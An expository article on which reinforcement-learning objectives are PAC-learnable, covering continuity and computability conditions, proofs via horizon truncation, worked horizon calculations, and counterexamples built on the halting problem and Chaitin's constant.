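# Which reward objectives are learnable: continuity and computability conditions for reinforcement learning

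## What does it mean for an objective to be learnable?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave by acting in an environment and observing what happens. At the start, the agent does not know how the environment responds to its actions, but it has an objective, a rule that gives each whole course of behaviour a numerical score. Its task is to find a way of acting whose expected score is as high as possible. The objective is usually a sum of numerical rewards, but it can be any such rule, including one based on a statement such as "reach the goal and never step in water".

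An objective is learnable if some algorithm is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy within a number of trials that the user can calculate in advance. No such algorithm exists for some objectives, including ones that seem simple, such as "eventually reach the goal."

*On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) gives a small example of why people care about objectives other than rewards. A robot starts in the corner of a grid with some water tiles and a goal. Its moves are slippery, and it slides off course with probability 0.1. The owner wants it to reach the goal and stay dry. The standard method is to give the robot a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for each step on water, and let it maximise the discounted total, in which later rewards and penalties count for less. Yang computed how often the resulting robot does what the owner wanted.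 If the penalty is too small, the robot wades through the water to save time. If it is too large, the robot never leaves its first tile, because standing still is the surest way to stay dry. The best penalties lie roughly between 0.5 and 4, and this range shifts with the discount rate. The owner would have to know how the environment behaves to choose the right penalty, but nobody knows that yet. It would be simpler to give the robot the real objective, if the robot could learn from it.

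### Environments, policies and trajectories

The theory models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀, and a transition function P. P gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. In the grid, the state is the robot's tile and P describes the slipping. The agent knows S, A and s₀, but not P.

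A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, which is enough for discounted rewards. Other objectives need memory. If a robot must fetch a parcel from one corner and then return to the door, it has to remember whether it has been to the corner to know which way to go from its current tile. So in the general theory, a policy maps the whole history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action.

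Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, an infinite sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The probability of a finite prefix is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. These prefix probabilities determine a unique probability distribution over infinite trajectories, and every expected score below is an average over that distribution.

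### Objectives and their value

An objective is a function κ that gives every infinite trajectory a bounded real score. The value V(π, M) of a policy π in an environment M is its expected score there. The optimal value opt(M) is the least upper bound of the values that policies can achieve in M. A policy π is ε-optimal in M if V(π, M) ≥ opt(M) − ε.

For a yes-or-no objective, the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a policy's value is its probability of success. A 0.05-optimal policy for "eventually reach the goal" succeeds with a probability at most five percentage points below the best achievable. Such a policy may still perform poorly, because if the best policy reaches the goal only 30% of the time, one that reaches it 25% of the time is 0.05-optimal.

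So far, κ is defined over one particular set of states and actions, but "reach the goal" should mean the same thing on a large grid as on a small one. A labelling function solves this by mapping each state and action of an environment to a feature, such as "goal", "water" or a number. The objective then scores sequences of features, so moving it to a new environment requires only a new labelling function. Ordinary rewards fit the same scheme. The objective is "add up the numbers with discounting", and the labelling function is what practitioners call the reward function.

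### Two ways to gather experience

In the first sampling model, the agent starts at s₀, and at every step it either takes an action and sees the next state or resets to s₀. In the second, the agent has a generative model, which is a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. A physical robot in unfamiliar territory has to use the first, while a robot in a good simulator can often use the second.

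Resets matter more here than in the classical theory. A discounted sum of rewards makes sense from any point of a trajectory onward, so an agent can keep learning without returning to the initial state. Yang points out that the value of a general objective is defined only from the initial state, and an agent that can no longer return there may be unable to learn what it needs to know about the beginning.

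An agent with a generative model can learn anything it could learn by acting with resets, because it can use the model to simulate episodes. An impossibility proof is therefore stronger if it holds even when the agent has a generative model. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) also describes an intermediate form of access, the local simulator, which lets the agent jump back to any state it has already visited. Yang counts each transition as one sample, whereas Li counts a whole episode as one sample in most settings. For a fixed episode length, the two counts differ only by a factor of that length.

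### The PAC guarantee

The central guarantee in this subject comes from the problem of learning to classify things from examples, for which Leslie Valiant proposed a criterion in 1984 that is now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the version Li gives, the learner sees randomly drawn labelled examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in a given class. The same learning rule must do this for every distribution the examples might come from.

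Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents that act. With probability at least 1 − δ, his algorithm finds a policy whose expected discounted reward from the initial state is within ε of optimal. Its running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, the largest reward and 1/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, removed Fiechter's assumption that the agent can reset. They also covered undiscounted reward, but their bound for that case depends on the mixing time of the optimal policy, roughly the time its average reward takes to settle. The "parallel sampling model" in a 1998 paper by Kearns and Singh is an early form of the generative model. Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis made the sample complexity of reinforcement learning a separate subject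 of study.

All of this concerned rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, extended the framework to objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about trajectories. The definition for objectives in general comes from Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An algorithm there has two parts. A sampling rule reads the record of transitions so far and picks the next action or a reset. When the record contains N transitions, a learning rule turns it into a policy π̂. The algorithm is PAC for κ in the environment M if, for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1,

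P[ V(π̂, M) ≥ opt(M) − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability P[·] is over the luck of the sampling. The objective κ is PAC-learnable if there is a function C such that fewer than

C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|)

samples are enough in every MDP with the right states and actions. An objective stated in terms of features is PAC-learnable if this holds under every labelling function.

The order of the quantifiers is crucial because the function C and the algorithm are fixed before the environment, so one algorithm with one bound must work for every possible P. Suppose a door opens with probability p each time a robot pushes it. The robot needs 1/p pushes on average, which is a hundred if p is 0.01 and a million if p is one in a million. For any door that can open, some finite number of pushes will almost certainly be enough, but no single number is enough for all such doors. A robot that has pushed ten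 thousand times without success cannot tell whether the door is locked or just rarely opens. This is why C may depend only on what the agent knows, which excludes the transition probabilities and anything computed from them, such as the smallest nonzero probability or the mixing time.

As printed, the 2023 definition introduces the algorithm after "for all" environments. Taken literally, this would allow a different algorithm for each environment. Every objective would then be learnable without any samples, because each algorithm could have the right policy built in. The 2021 paper has the intended order, with one algorithm for all environments and all labelling functions.

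The 2021 definition requires the number of samples to be polynomial in the four quantities. The 2023 definition drops this requirement, so an objective can count as learnable even if the number of samples it needs is exponential in the number of states. A positive result under the 2023 definition may therefore cover objectives that need too many samples to learn in practice. The change hardly affects the negative results, because the lower bound that Yang and colleagues prove for "eventually reach the goal" grows without limit as one transition probability shrinks towards zero, so no function of the four permitted quantities, polynomial or not, can stay above it. The 2023 paper also has a stricter version of the definition that bounds computation steps as well as samples, under which the objective must be something a program can evaluate.

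### Counting mistakes, converging, and regret

Some papers state the PAC guarantee as a bound on mistakes. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), the algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and a policy that is not ε-optimal counts as a mistake. With high probability, the algorithm makes at most N mistakes over the whole infinite run, though they can happen at any time. Again, N may depend only on known quantities. The same objectives are learnable under both definitions. An algorithm that meets the first definition can keep outputting its final policy forever, so it makes a bounded number of mistakes. Conversely, if we run a mistake-bounded algorithm for many times N steps and pick one of its policies at random, that policy is very probably ε-optimal.

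Convergence in the limit is a weaker property, requiring only that the values of the successive policies tend to opt(M) with probability 1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, converges in this sense for discounted rewards. But the rate of convergence can depend on P, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm converges in the limit for all LTL objectives. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2024 paper by Le and colleagues with the first method that does.

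Palasamudram and colleagues add a more direct method for "eventually reach the goal", which illustrates what convergence leaves out. Their algorithm works in stages. In stage k it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2^k. It then runs enough simulations that, if the assumption holds, the resulting policy is within 1/2^k of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. The assumption holds from some stage on. An MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest gap in value between the optimal ones and the rest. Once 1/2^k falls below that gap, any such policy within 1/2^k of optimal must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage onward every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

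This conclusion is stronger than PAC in one respect, since PAC does not guarantee exact optimality. But the stage at which the agent becomes optimal depends on the smallest transition probability and on the gap. The agent knows neither, so it cannot tell when it has reached that stage.

Regret is the total shortfall from the optimal value that the agent accumulates while it learns. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that regret suits long-running systems that can tolerate occasional mistakes but is a poor fit for a clinical trial. An agent's average shortfall can go to zero while it keeps making bad choices forever, though more and more rarely. Regret and PAC guarantees are still closely related. Steier describes a stronger form of PAC, due to Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, that limits the number of ε-suboptimal episodes for all ε at once and so yields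 a regret bound. Conversely, if a regret bound contains only known quantities and grows more slowly than the number of fixed-length rounds, picking one of the agent's past policies at random gives a PAC guarantee. So if an objective is not PAC-learnable, any regret bound for it that grows this slowly must contain a quantity the agent does not know.

### Five objectives and their verdicts

Five objectives will serve as standing examples. In the table, rᵢ is the reward at step i.

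| Objective | Score of a trajectory | PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon reward | r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H, for a fixed H | Yes |
| Discounted reward | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, for a fixed γ below 1 | Yes |
| Long-run average reward | the average reward per step, as the number of steps goes to infinity | No |
| "Eventually reach the goal" | 1 if the trajectory ever visits the goal, otherwise 0 | No |
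| "Always stay safe" | 1 if every state is safe, otherwise 0 | No |

The average-reward objective needs a slightly different definition if it is to score individual trajectories. Textbooks usually average the expected rewards, which scores only the policy as a whole. Averaging the rewards along each trajectory can fail because the running average doesn't always converge. The lower limit of the running averages gives every trajectory a score, and for memoryless policies in a finite MDP, the expected score equals the textbook average.

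The last two objectives, written in LTL as "F goal" (eventually reach the goal) and "G safe" (always stay safe), describe two standard exercises in the field: getting an underpowered car to the top of a hill and keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Yang and colleagues and Alur and colleagues independently proved, at about the same time, that "G safe" is not PAC-learnable, and both arguments also cover "F goal". Long-run average reward is not PAC-learnable either because, as Alur and colleagues point out, safety can be written as an average reward. If the reward is 1 per step until the first unsafe state and 0 from then on, the long-run average is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for any other.

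A "No" in the table means that no algorithm has a budget, fixed in advance, that is sufficient for all possible transition probabilities. Agents can still learn in particular environments, and many do learn to get the car up the hill.

The objective "reach the goal without stepping on water" is not PAC-learnable, but "reach the goal without stepping on water within 15 steps" is, because the first 15 steps determine whether the agent succeeds. Discounted reward is similar even though it has no deadline, because rewards far in the future barely affect the total. Both the 15-step objective and discounted reward are continuous, which means that a long enough initial segment of the trajectory determines the score to any desired accuracy.

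## Why is a continuous objective learnable?

If an objective is continuous, the agent can ignore everything after some step H and lose only a little accuracy. The remaining problem has a fixed number of steps, and algorithms with a PAC guarantee already exist for such problems. Yang and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea in 2023.

### Distance between trajectories

Continuity means that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output, so it requires a notion of distance between trajectories. The standard choice is the prefix distance

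d(w, w′) = 2^(−L),

where L is the number of steps on which w and w′ agree before they first differ. A step here is a state together with the action taken in it. Two trajectories that differ in their first step are at distance 1. If they first differ in their fourth step, L is 3 and the distance is 1/8. Identical trajectories are at distance 0. Whatever happens after the first difference has no effect on the distance, so two trajectories that part for a single step and then run identically forever are as far apart as two that never resemble each other again.

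An objective κ is continuous at a trajectory w if, for every ε > 0, there is an H such that every trajectory that agrees with w for H steps has a score within ε of κ(w). This H may be different for different w. The objective is uniformly continuous if a single H works everywhere:

for every ε > 0 there is an H such that |κ(w) − κ(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ agree for H steps.

The modulus of continuity gives a sufficient H for each ε. A learner needs uniform continuity because it must choose H before it observes the trajectories.

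Game theorists call the same condition "continuity at infinity". He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine with using it in 1983 to show that certain infinite games have equilibria. The 1983 paper, reprinted as Fudenberg and Levine (2008), *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, obtains the equilibria of an infinite game as limits of approximate equilibria of truncated games. The learning theorem also uses truncation, but for a single agent in an unknown environment.

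### Why finite sets make continuity uniform

With finitely many states and actions, every continuous objective is uniformly continuous. Yang and colleagues derive this from the Heine–Cantor theorem, but a direct argument also works.

Suppose κ is not uniformly continuous. Then there is some ε > 0 such that, for every H, two trajectories agree for H steps but have scores that differ by more than ε. Call a finite prefix "undecided" if it has two continuations whose scores differ by more than ε. There are undecided prefixes of every length, and any shortened version of an undecided prefix is also undecided. We now build a trajectory w one step at a time. There are at most |S||A| possible first steps and infinitely many undecided prefixes, so at least one first step begins infinitely many of them. We choose that step, then choose each later step in the same way, so every prefix of w is undecided.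 Therefore κ is not continuous at w, because if it were, all continuations of some prefix of w would score within ε/2 of κ(w), and so within ε of each other.

The argument fails with infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent's first action is to name a whole number n, and it scores 1 if it is at the goal at step n and 0 otherwise. Each trajectory's score is fixed by step n, so the objective is continuous. But no single H is enough for all trajectories, because the agent can always name a number larger than H.

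The set of possible features can also be infinite, even when the environment is finite. Yang and colleagues define discounted reward over sequences of arbitrary rational numbers. This objective is not continuous, since a large enough reward at a late step outweighs any discount. The theorem still applies because a labelling function on a finite environment produces only finitely many different rewards. Once we fix the labelling function, the objective is continuous, with an H that depends on the largest reward. If an objective is uniformly continuous over all feature sequences, the same H works in every environment, because trajectories that agree for H steps also have labels that agree for at least H steps.

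### The proof

The theorem is that every uniformly continuous objective κ is PAC-learnable, if we count samples and ignore computation. To prove it, fix ε and δ, and let η be a smaller error, to be chosen at the end. Because κ is uniformly continuous, there is an H such that any two trajectories that agree for the first H steps have scores within η of each other. The theorem requires only that H exists. Whether a program can find H depends on computability.

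The first step is to cut the trajectory. Pick any state and any action, and call the pair x. Define a new objective that keeps the first H steps of a trajectory, replaces everything after them with x repeated forever, and scores the result:

κ_H(w) = κ(first H steps of w, then x, x, x, …).

A trajectory and its replacement agree for the first H steps, so κ_H(w) is within η of κ(w) for every w. This holds even if the environment can't produce an endless repetition of x, because κ assigns a score to every sequence.

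The new objective depends on only H steps, but it may depend on all of them together, while standard algorithms require a reward that depends on the current state and action. The second step of the proof therefore constructs an enlarged MDP in which each state is the full history of states and actions since the start. Taking an action extends the history by that action and the next state, with the same probabilities as in the original environment. Every reward is zero except the last, which equals κ_H of the completed history. The agent can run this enlarged MDP in the real environment by recording its history and resetting after H steps.

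A memoryless policy in the enlarged MDP is a policy with memory in the original one, so the change does not rule out any useful behaviour. The robot that must fetch a parcel and then return to the door can tell from its current state in the enlarged MDP whether it has been to the corner yet. The enlarged MDP is finite, although the number of histories grows exponentially with H.

The third step is to run a PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards on the enlarged MDP. Yang and colleagues use ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates), which Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) designed in *Policy Certificates*. Before each episode, ORLC uses the transitions and rewards seen so far to compute an upper estimate of what each action could achieve. It selects the policy with the highest upper estimates and computes a lower estimate of that policy's value. The gap between the upper and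 lower estimates is the policy's certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy that ORLC runs falls short of the optimum by more than its certificate.

Dann and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the certificate exceeds η in at most about

(SAH²/η² + S²AH³/η) · ln(1/δ)

episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions in the MDP that ORLC runs on, which here is the enlarged one. The agent can therefore stop at the first certificate of η or less and return that policy. The policy covers only the first H steps, and after that the agent may do anything. ORLC expects rewards between 0 and 1, so an objective with a different range needs rescaling first, along with η.

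This bound depends only on ε, δ, |S|, |A| and the objective, not on the transition probabilities, so it meets the definition of PAC-learnability. The argument would also work with any other finite-horizon PAC algorithm in place of ORLC. Steier describes several later results, including matching upper and lower bounds of order SAH³/ε² episodes for MDPs whose transition probabilities may change from step to step.

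### Adding up the errors

It remains to choose η. Write V_H and opt_H for values under the cut objective κ_H, and π̂ for the policy that the algorithm returns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π̂) ≥ V_H(π̂) − η ≥ opt_H − 2η ≥ opt − 3η.

The first η accounts for how much cutting can overstate the learned policy's value, the second for the learning error, and the third for how much cutting can understate the best policy's value. Setting η = ε/3 makes π̂ ε-optimal, which completes the proof.

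Yang and colleagues count only two errors and set η = ε/2, as does Yang's 2025 thesis. An example shows that counting two errors is not always enough. Suppose η is 0.1 and the robot first chooses left or right. After "left", the best continuation scores 0.5, but the fixed continuation x, x, x, … scores 0.4. After "right", the fixed continuation scores 0.3, but the robot's actual behaviour after the deadline scores 0.2. Under the cut objective, "right" is only 0.1 worse than "left", so an algorithm with a learning error of 0.1 may return it. The true loss is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or 3η.

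The slip is harmless, because replacing ε/2 with ε/3 repairs the proof and lengthens the horizon only a little. The original ε/2 is correct when cutting can lower a score but never raise it, because the first of the three errors then disappears.

### How long must the horizon be?

Take discounted reward with rewards between 0 and 1, and multiply the total by 1 − γ so that scores also run from 0 to 1:

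κ(w) = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

If two trajectories agree for H steps, their scores can differ only through the rewards from step H onward. The difference is largest when one trajectory earns 1 at every later step and the other earns 0, which gives

(1 − γ)(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = γ^H.

Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1. Each of the three errors may be at most ε/3 = 1/30, so H must satisfy 0.9^H ≤ 1/30. Since 0.9^32 is about 0.0343 and 0.9^33 is about 0.0309, the smallest horizon that works is H = 33. If the limit were ε/2, it would be H = 29. For this objective, 29 is enough if the agent counts all rewards after the deadline as zero, because then cutting off those rewards can only lower the score.

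The horizon H depends far more on the discount factor γ than on the accuracy ε. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with the same ε increases H from 33 to 339, while making ε ten times smaller with γ still at 0.9 increases H only to 55.

Yang gives another example, in which the robot must reach the goal and avoid water before a random deadline. At every step the deadline arrives with probability 1/15, so the robot has 15 steps on average. A trajectory's score is the probability, over the random deadline, that it succeeds in time. If two trajectories agree for H steps, they succeed or fail together whenever the deadline falls within those steps, so their scores differ by at most the chance of a later deadline, (14/15)^H. This objective is not an LTL formula, because its score can be any number between 0 and 1, but the theorem covers it because it is continuous.

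The table compares these objectives with two that fail the condition. The last column gives the smallest H for which the difference is at most 1/30.

| Objective | Largest difference in score after H shared steps | Horizon for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal and avoid water within 15 steps | 0 once H is at least 15 | 15 |
| Normalised discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.9^H | 33 |
| Reach the goal and avoid water before a random deadline, 15 steps on average | (14/15)^H | 50 |
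| "Eventually reach the goal" | 1 for every H | none |
| Long-run average reward, rewards from 0 to 1 | 1 for every H | none |

### Two objectives that are not continuous

The objective "eventually reach the goal" gives a score of 0 to a trajectory that never visits the goal and a score of 1 to one that matches it for H steps and then visits the goal, however large H is. The objective is therefore discontinuous at every trajectory that never reaches the goal. It is continuous at all others, because the score is fixed once the goal has been visited. "Always stay safe" is discontinuous at the trajectories that stay safe forever, because one unsafe state fixes the score at 0 but no finite number of safe steps fixes it at 1.

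If we cut this objective at H anyway and fill the tail with a non-goal state, it becomes "reach the goal within H steps", and the learned policy can be bad. Suppose the robot can jump across a pit to the goal, which works half the time and otherwise leaves it in the pit for good. It can also push a door that opens very rarely but leads straight to the goal. Pushing forever succeeds with probability 1. But if the door is unlikely to open within H pushes, jumping scores higher under the cut objective, so the robot learns to jump and succeeds only half the time. Increasing H doesn't solve the problem, because some other environment has a door that opens even more rarely. This example shows only that cutting fails for this objective, and ruling out every other algorithm takes a separate argument.

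Long-run average reward is discontinuous at every trajectory, whereas "eventually reach the goal" is at least continuous at the successful ones. Changing the first million rewards of a trajectory doesn't change its average over the whole infinite run. Any prefix can be followed by rewards of 1 forever, for a score of 1, or rewards of 0 forever, for a score of 0. Early actions can still matter, since a wrong turn may cut the agent off from the rewarding part of the environment, but the agent learns nothing directly about the score from its early rewards.

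### A learnable objective that is not continuous

Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues show this with an objective over two features, a and b. Its score is 1 for every sequence except

abaabaaab…,

in which each run of a's is one longer than the last. This single sequence scores 0. The objective is discontinuous there, because a sequence can match it for H steps, then depart from it, and score 1.

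They argue that the objective is learnable because a Markov chain with finitely many states has zero probability of producing this sequence. They conclude that every policy scores 1 in every environment, which would leave nothing to learn. But that conclusion holds only for policies without memory, and their definition lets a policy use its whole history. In an environment with one state and two actions, labelled a and b, a policy that counts its steps can produce the sequence with certainty and score 0.

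The conclusion still holds, because any memoryless policy achieves the highest possible score. Such a policy turns the environment into a chain with a finite number n of state–action pairs. Suppose the chain can produce n + 1 a's in a row. It must visit some pair twice while doing so, which means it can repeat that loop and produce an extra a where the sequence requires a b. There is some c > 0 such that the chance of this mistake is at least c at the end of every long run of a's. The chance of getting through k long runs without a mistake is then at most (1 − c)^k, which goes to zero as k grows, and the forbidden sequence contains infinitely many long runs. If the chain can't produce n + 1 a's in a row, it can't produce the sequence at all. In both cases, the policy scores 1 with probability 1, so an algorithm can return any memoryless policy without taking any samples.

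The example works because continuity is a condition on every trajectory, while a policy's value is an average, which trajectories of probability zero don't affect. The objective is artificial, and Yang and colleagues know of none in the literature that resembles it. They conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, existing PAC-learnable objectives.

LTL objectives have no such gap. Two scores that are each 0 or 1 and differ by at most 1/2 must be equal, so a yes-or-no objective is continuous only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine the answer. LTL formulas with this property are called finitary, and Yang and colleagues had already proved that no other LTL formulas are PAC-learnable.

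## What does computability add to continuity?

The proof that continuous objectives are learnable relies on a horizon H, after which the rest of the trajectory hardly affects the score, but it gives no method for finding H. It also assumes that the agent can look up the exact score of any trajectory. A learner that runs on a computer has to calculate both H and the score, which it can do if the objective is computable. Every computable objective is also continuous.

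### Computing with infinite inputs

An ordinary program reads a finite input, prints an answer and stops. A trajectory is infinite, and its score is a real number that may have infinitely many digits, so no program can read the whole input or print the whole output. Yang and colleagues therefore use a definition from Klaus Weihrauch's textbook *Computable Analysis* (2000). A Type-2 Turing machine reads an infinite input tape and runs forever, printing onto an output tape that it can never go back and correct. An objective κ is computable if such a machine, with a trajectory w on its input tape, prints rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … such that

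|κ(w) − qₙ| ≤ 2^(−n) for every n.

We can think of this as a single program that takes a number n, reads the trajectory one step at a time, and prints qₙ. For discounted reward, the program adds up rewards until the remaining ones can't change the total by more than 2^(−n).

The definition requires a known error for each output. For the objective "eventually reach the goal", a program can print 0 until it sees the goal and 1 from then on. Its outputs converge to the right score on every trajectory, but any 0 may be wrong by 1, so the program does not meet the definition. Its outputs are still lower bounds that rise to the score, which makes the objective "lower semicomputable". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this weaker property generally implies only lower semicontinuity, which is half of continuity. If two trajectories agree for long enough,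 the second can't score much lower than the first, but it can score much higher.

Arithmetic, logarithms, maxima and absolute values are computable on real numbers, but exact comparison is not. Yang cites Weihrauch's theorem that no way of representing real numbers makes "x = y" or "x ≤ y" computable. If two numbers are equal, approximations to them never rule out a tiny difference.

Adding a pass mark can therefore make a computable objective uncomputable. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, γ is 1/2, and a trajectory scores 1 if its discounted total is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. The rewards 0, 1, 1, 1, … add up to exactly 1, so that trajectory passes, but changing any one of the later 1s to 0 would make it fail, so no finite number of steps determines the result. A designer can avoid the problem with a score that changes gradually, such as one that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the total goes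 from 0.9 to 1.

### From a program to a horizon

The program prints qₙ after a finite time, so it reads only finitely many steps of w. It prints the same qₙ for any other trajectory w′ that agrees with w on those steps. The scores κ(w) and κ(w′) are both within 2^(−n) of qₙ, so they differ by at most 2 · 2^(−n). Since n can be as large as we like, κ is continuous at w. If there are finitely many states and actions, κ is also uniformly continuous, so it has a modulus of continuity.

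Yang and colleagues adapt a stronger result from Weihrauch, which is that a program can compute the modulus. Given ε, it does the following:

1. Set n = ⌈log₂(2/ε)⌉, the smallest whole number for which 2 · 2^(−n) ≤ ε. Start with H = 1.
2. Run the program for qₙ on every possible sequence of H steps.
3. If the program asks for a further step on any of these sequences, increase H by 1 and go back to step 2. Otherwise, return H.

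The result is a valid horizon because the program prints the same qₙ for any two trajectories that agree for H steps, so their scores differ by at most ε.

The search always ends. Each run in step 2 finishes because the program prints qₙ on every infinite trajectory, so on a finite sequence it either prints qₙ or tries to read past the end. If H increased forever, some sequence of every length would be too short for the program to print qₙ. The step-by-step construction from the proof that continuity is uniform would then give an infinite trajectory whose prefixes are all too short. The program would never print qₙ on this trajectory, which contradicts the assumption that it prints qₙ on every infinite trajectory.

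The published versions omit the 2 in step 1. The 2023 paper and Yang's thesis both set n = ⌈log₂ ε⌉, which is zero or negative when ε is at most 1. Correcting only the sign would still leave n too small. Suppose an objective scores 0 or 1/2 depending on the tenth action, and ε is 1/4. The sign-corrected formula gives n = 2, and the program may print 1/4 without reading anything, because 1/4 is within 2^(−2) of both possible scores. The search would then return H = 1, although the scores of two trajectories that agree for nine steps can differ by 1/2. With the correct value, n = 3, the program has to read the tenth action because no number is within 1/8 of both 0 and 1/2.

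### The computability theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that every computable objective is PAC-learnable even under the stricter definition, which bounds computation steps as well as samples.

To prove this, fix ε and δ, and choose n so that 2^(−n) ≤ ε/3. The search above, run with this n, returns an H such that the program prints qₙ after reading at most H steps of any trajectory. Let g(w) be the qₙ it prints for trajectory w. Then g depends only on the first H steps and is within ε/3 of κ(w) for every w.

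The rest follows the continuity proof. The agent runs a PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards on the enlarged MDP of histories, with g as the final reward and a learning error of ε/3. The three errors again add up to at most ε. This proof doesn't need the factor of 2 because it compares each score with a printed number, whereas the modulus compares two scores.

The calculation of H and g uses the objective, ε, |S| and |A|, but not the environment's transition probabilities. The finite-horizon algorithm does a finite amount of work in each episode, and the agent can calculate in advance how many episodes are enough. This bounds both samples and computation in terms of the permitted quantities.

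The proof uses computability only to find a horizon and to approximate the score of a history. Conversely, the objective is computable if a program can compute a modulus of continuity and approximate the score of every finite history followed by some fixed filler step repeated forever. The program reads up to the horizon, adds the filler and prints the approximate score. So for finitely many states and actions, computability adds exactly these two abilities to continuity.

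### Applying the theorem to a reward machine

To apply the theorem, a designer only has to write a program that scores trajectories and prove a bound on its error. Yang and colleagues do this for reward machines, using the version that Camacho and colleagues defined in 2019. A reward machine is a finite automaton that takes facts about the environment as input and gives rewards as it moves between internal states. A reward machine for a robot that carries parcels from a corner to a door needs two states, "empty-handed" and "carrying". It switches to "carrying" when the robot reaches the corner. When the robot then reaches the door, the machine gives a reward of 1 and switches back. An ordinary reward function for being at the door would also reward visits without a parcel.

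The score is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r_k is the reward at step k. To compute it, a program follows the machine for H steps and adds up the discounted rewards. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the part it leaves out is at most

r_max · γ^H / (1 − γ).

The program tries H = 1, 2, 3 and so on until this bound is at most 2^(−n). Such an H exists because γ is less than 1. The program can make the comparison exactly because all the numbers are rational. The objective is therefore computable, and by the theorem it is PAC-learnable.

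Suppose γ is 0.9, r_max is 1 and ε is 0.1. The proof requires an accuracy of 1/30, and n = 5 is enough because 2^(−5) = 1/32. The horizon H must then satisfy 10 · 0.9^H ≤ 1/32. The left side is about 0.0338 for H = 54 and 0.0304 for H = 55, so the horizon is 55 steps. Doubling r_max increases the horizon only to 62 steps.

The published formula for H doesn't work for this example because it divides by ⌈log₂ γ⌉, which is zero whenever γ is between 1/2 and 1. Searching for the smallest sufficient H, as above, fixes the proof.

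### A continuous objective that no program can learn

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs. We can use his result to build an objective that is continuous but not computable.

Suppose all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an environment has one state and two actions, a and b. At step i, action a adds 2^(−i) to the score if program i halts, and action b adds it if program i doesn't halt. The best possible score is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If two trajectories agree for H steps, their scores differ by at most 2^(−H), so the objective is continuous and its horizon is easy to calculate. A bounded number of samples is therefore enough, by the continuity theorem. In fact, the agent needs no samples, because an environment with one state has no unknown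 transitions.

But no single program can learn this objective for every ε. Suppose one could. To find out whether program i halts, we would run the learner with ε = 2^(−i)/4. The environment always returns the same state, so sampling involves no randomness and the learner must return an ε-optimal policy. If that policy takes the wrong action at step i with probability p, it loses at least p · 2^(−i), so p is at most 1/4. We could then calculate the probability that the policy chooses a at step i by summing over the finitely many histories that lead there. Program i halts if this probability is at least 3/4 and doesn't halt if it is at most 1/4, so we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

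For any particular ε, a suitable program exists, but no single program produces the right answers for every ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, all the steps after the fourth are worth only 1/16 together, so a program with the right answers for the first four built in is good enough.

In this example the agent can calculate the horizon but not the scores, and the reverse is also possible. For each program i that halts, let an objective add 2^(−i) to the score if the agent takes action b at step T, where T is the number of steps the program runs before halting. The score of any finite history followed by a's forever is computable, because only programs that halt within the length of the history can add to it. The objective is also continuous. But if program i halts, a horizon for an accuracy finer than 2^(−i) must be at least T. If we could calculate that horizon, we could solve the halting problem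 by running program i for that many steps and seeing whether it had halted.

### Learnable without being computable

Computability is not necessary for learning, even for a continuous objective. Yang takes any computable objective and adds Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly generated program halts. No program can compute this number to arbitrary accuracy. The new objective is uncomputable, since subtracting the original objective from it would give the constant. But every policy's value rises by the same amount, so the same policies are ε-optimal, and a learner can ignore the constant.

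Even if we weaken the condition in response to this example and require only that differences between scores be computable, it is still not necessary for learning. If we multiply a computable objective by Chaitin's constant, which lies between 0 and 1, the differences generally become uncomputable. Yet any policy that is ε-optimal for the original objective is also ε-optimal for the new one, because the multiplication cannot increase its shortfall. A learner can often find a good policy without knowing the policy's exact value.

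### Computable learning in classification

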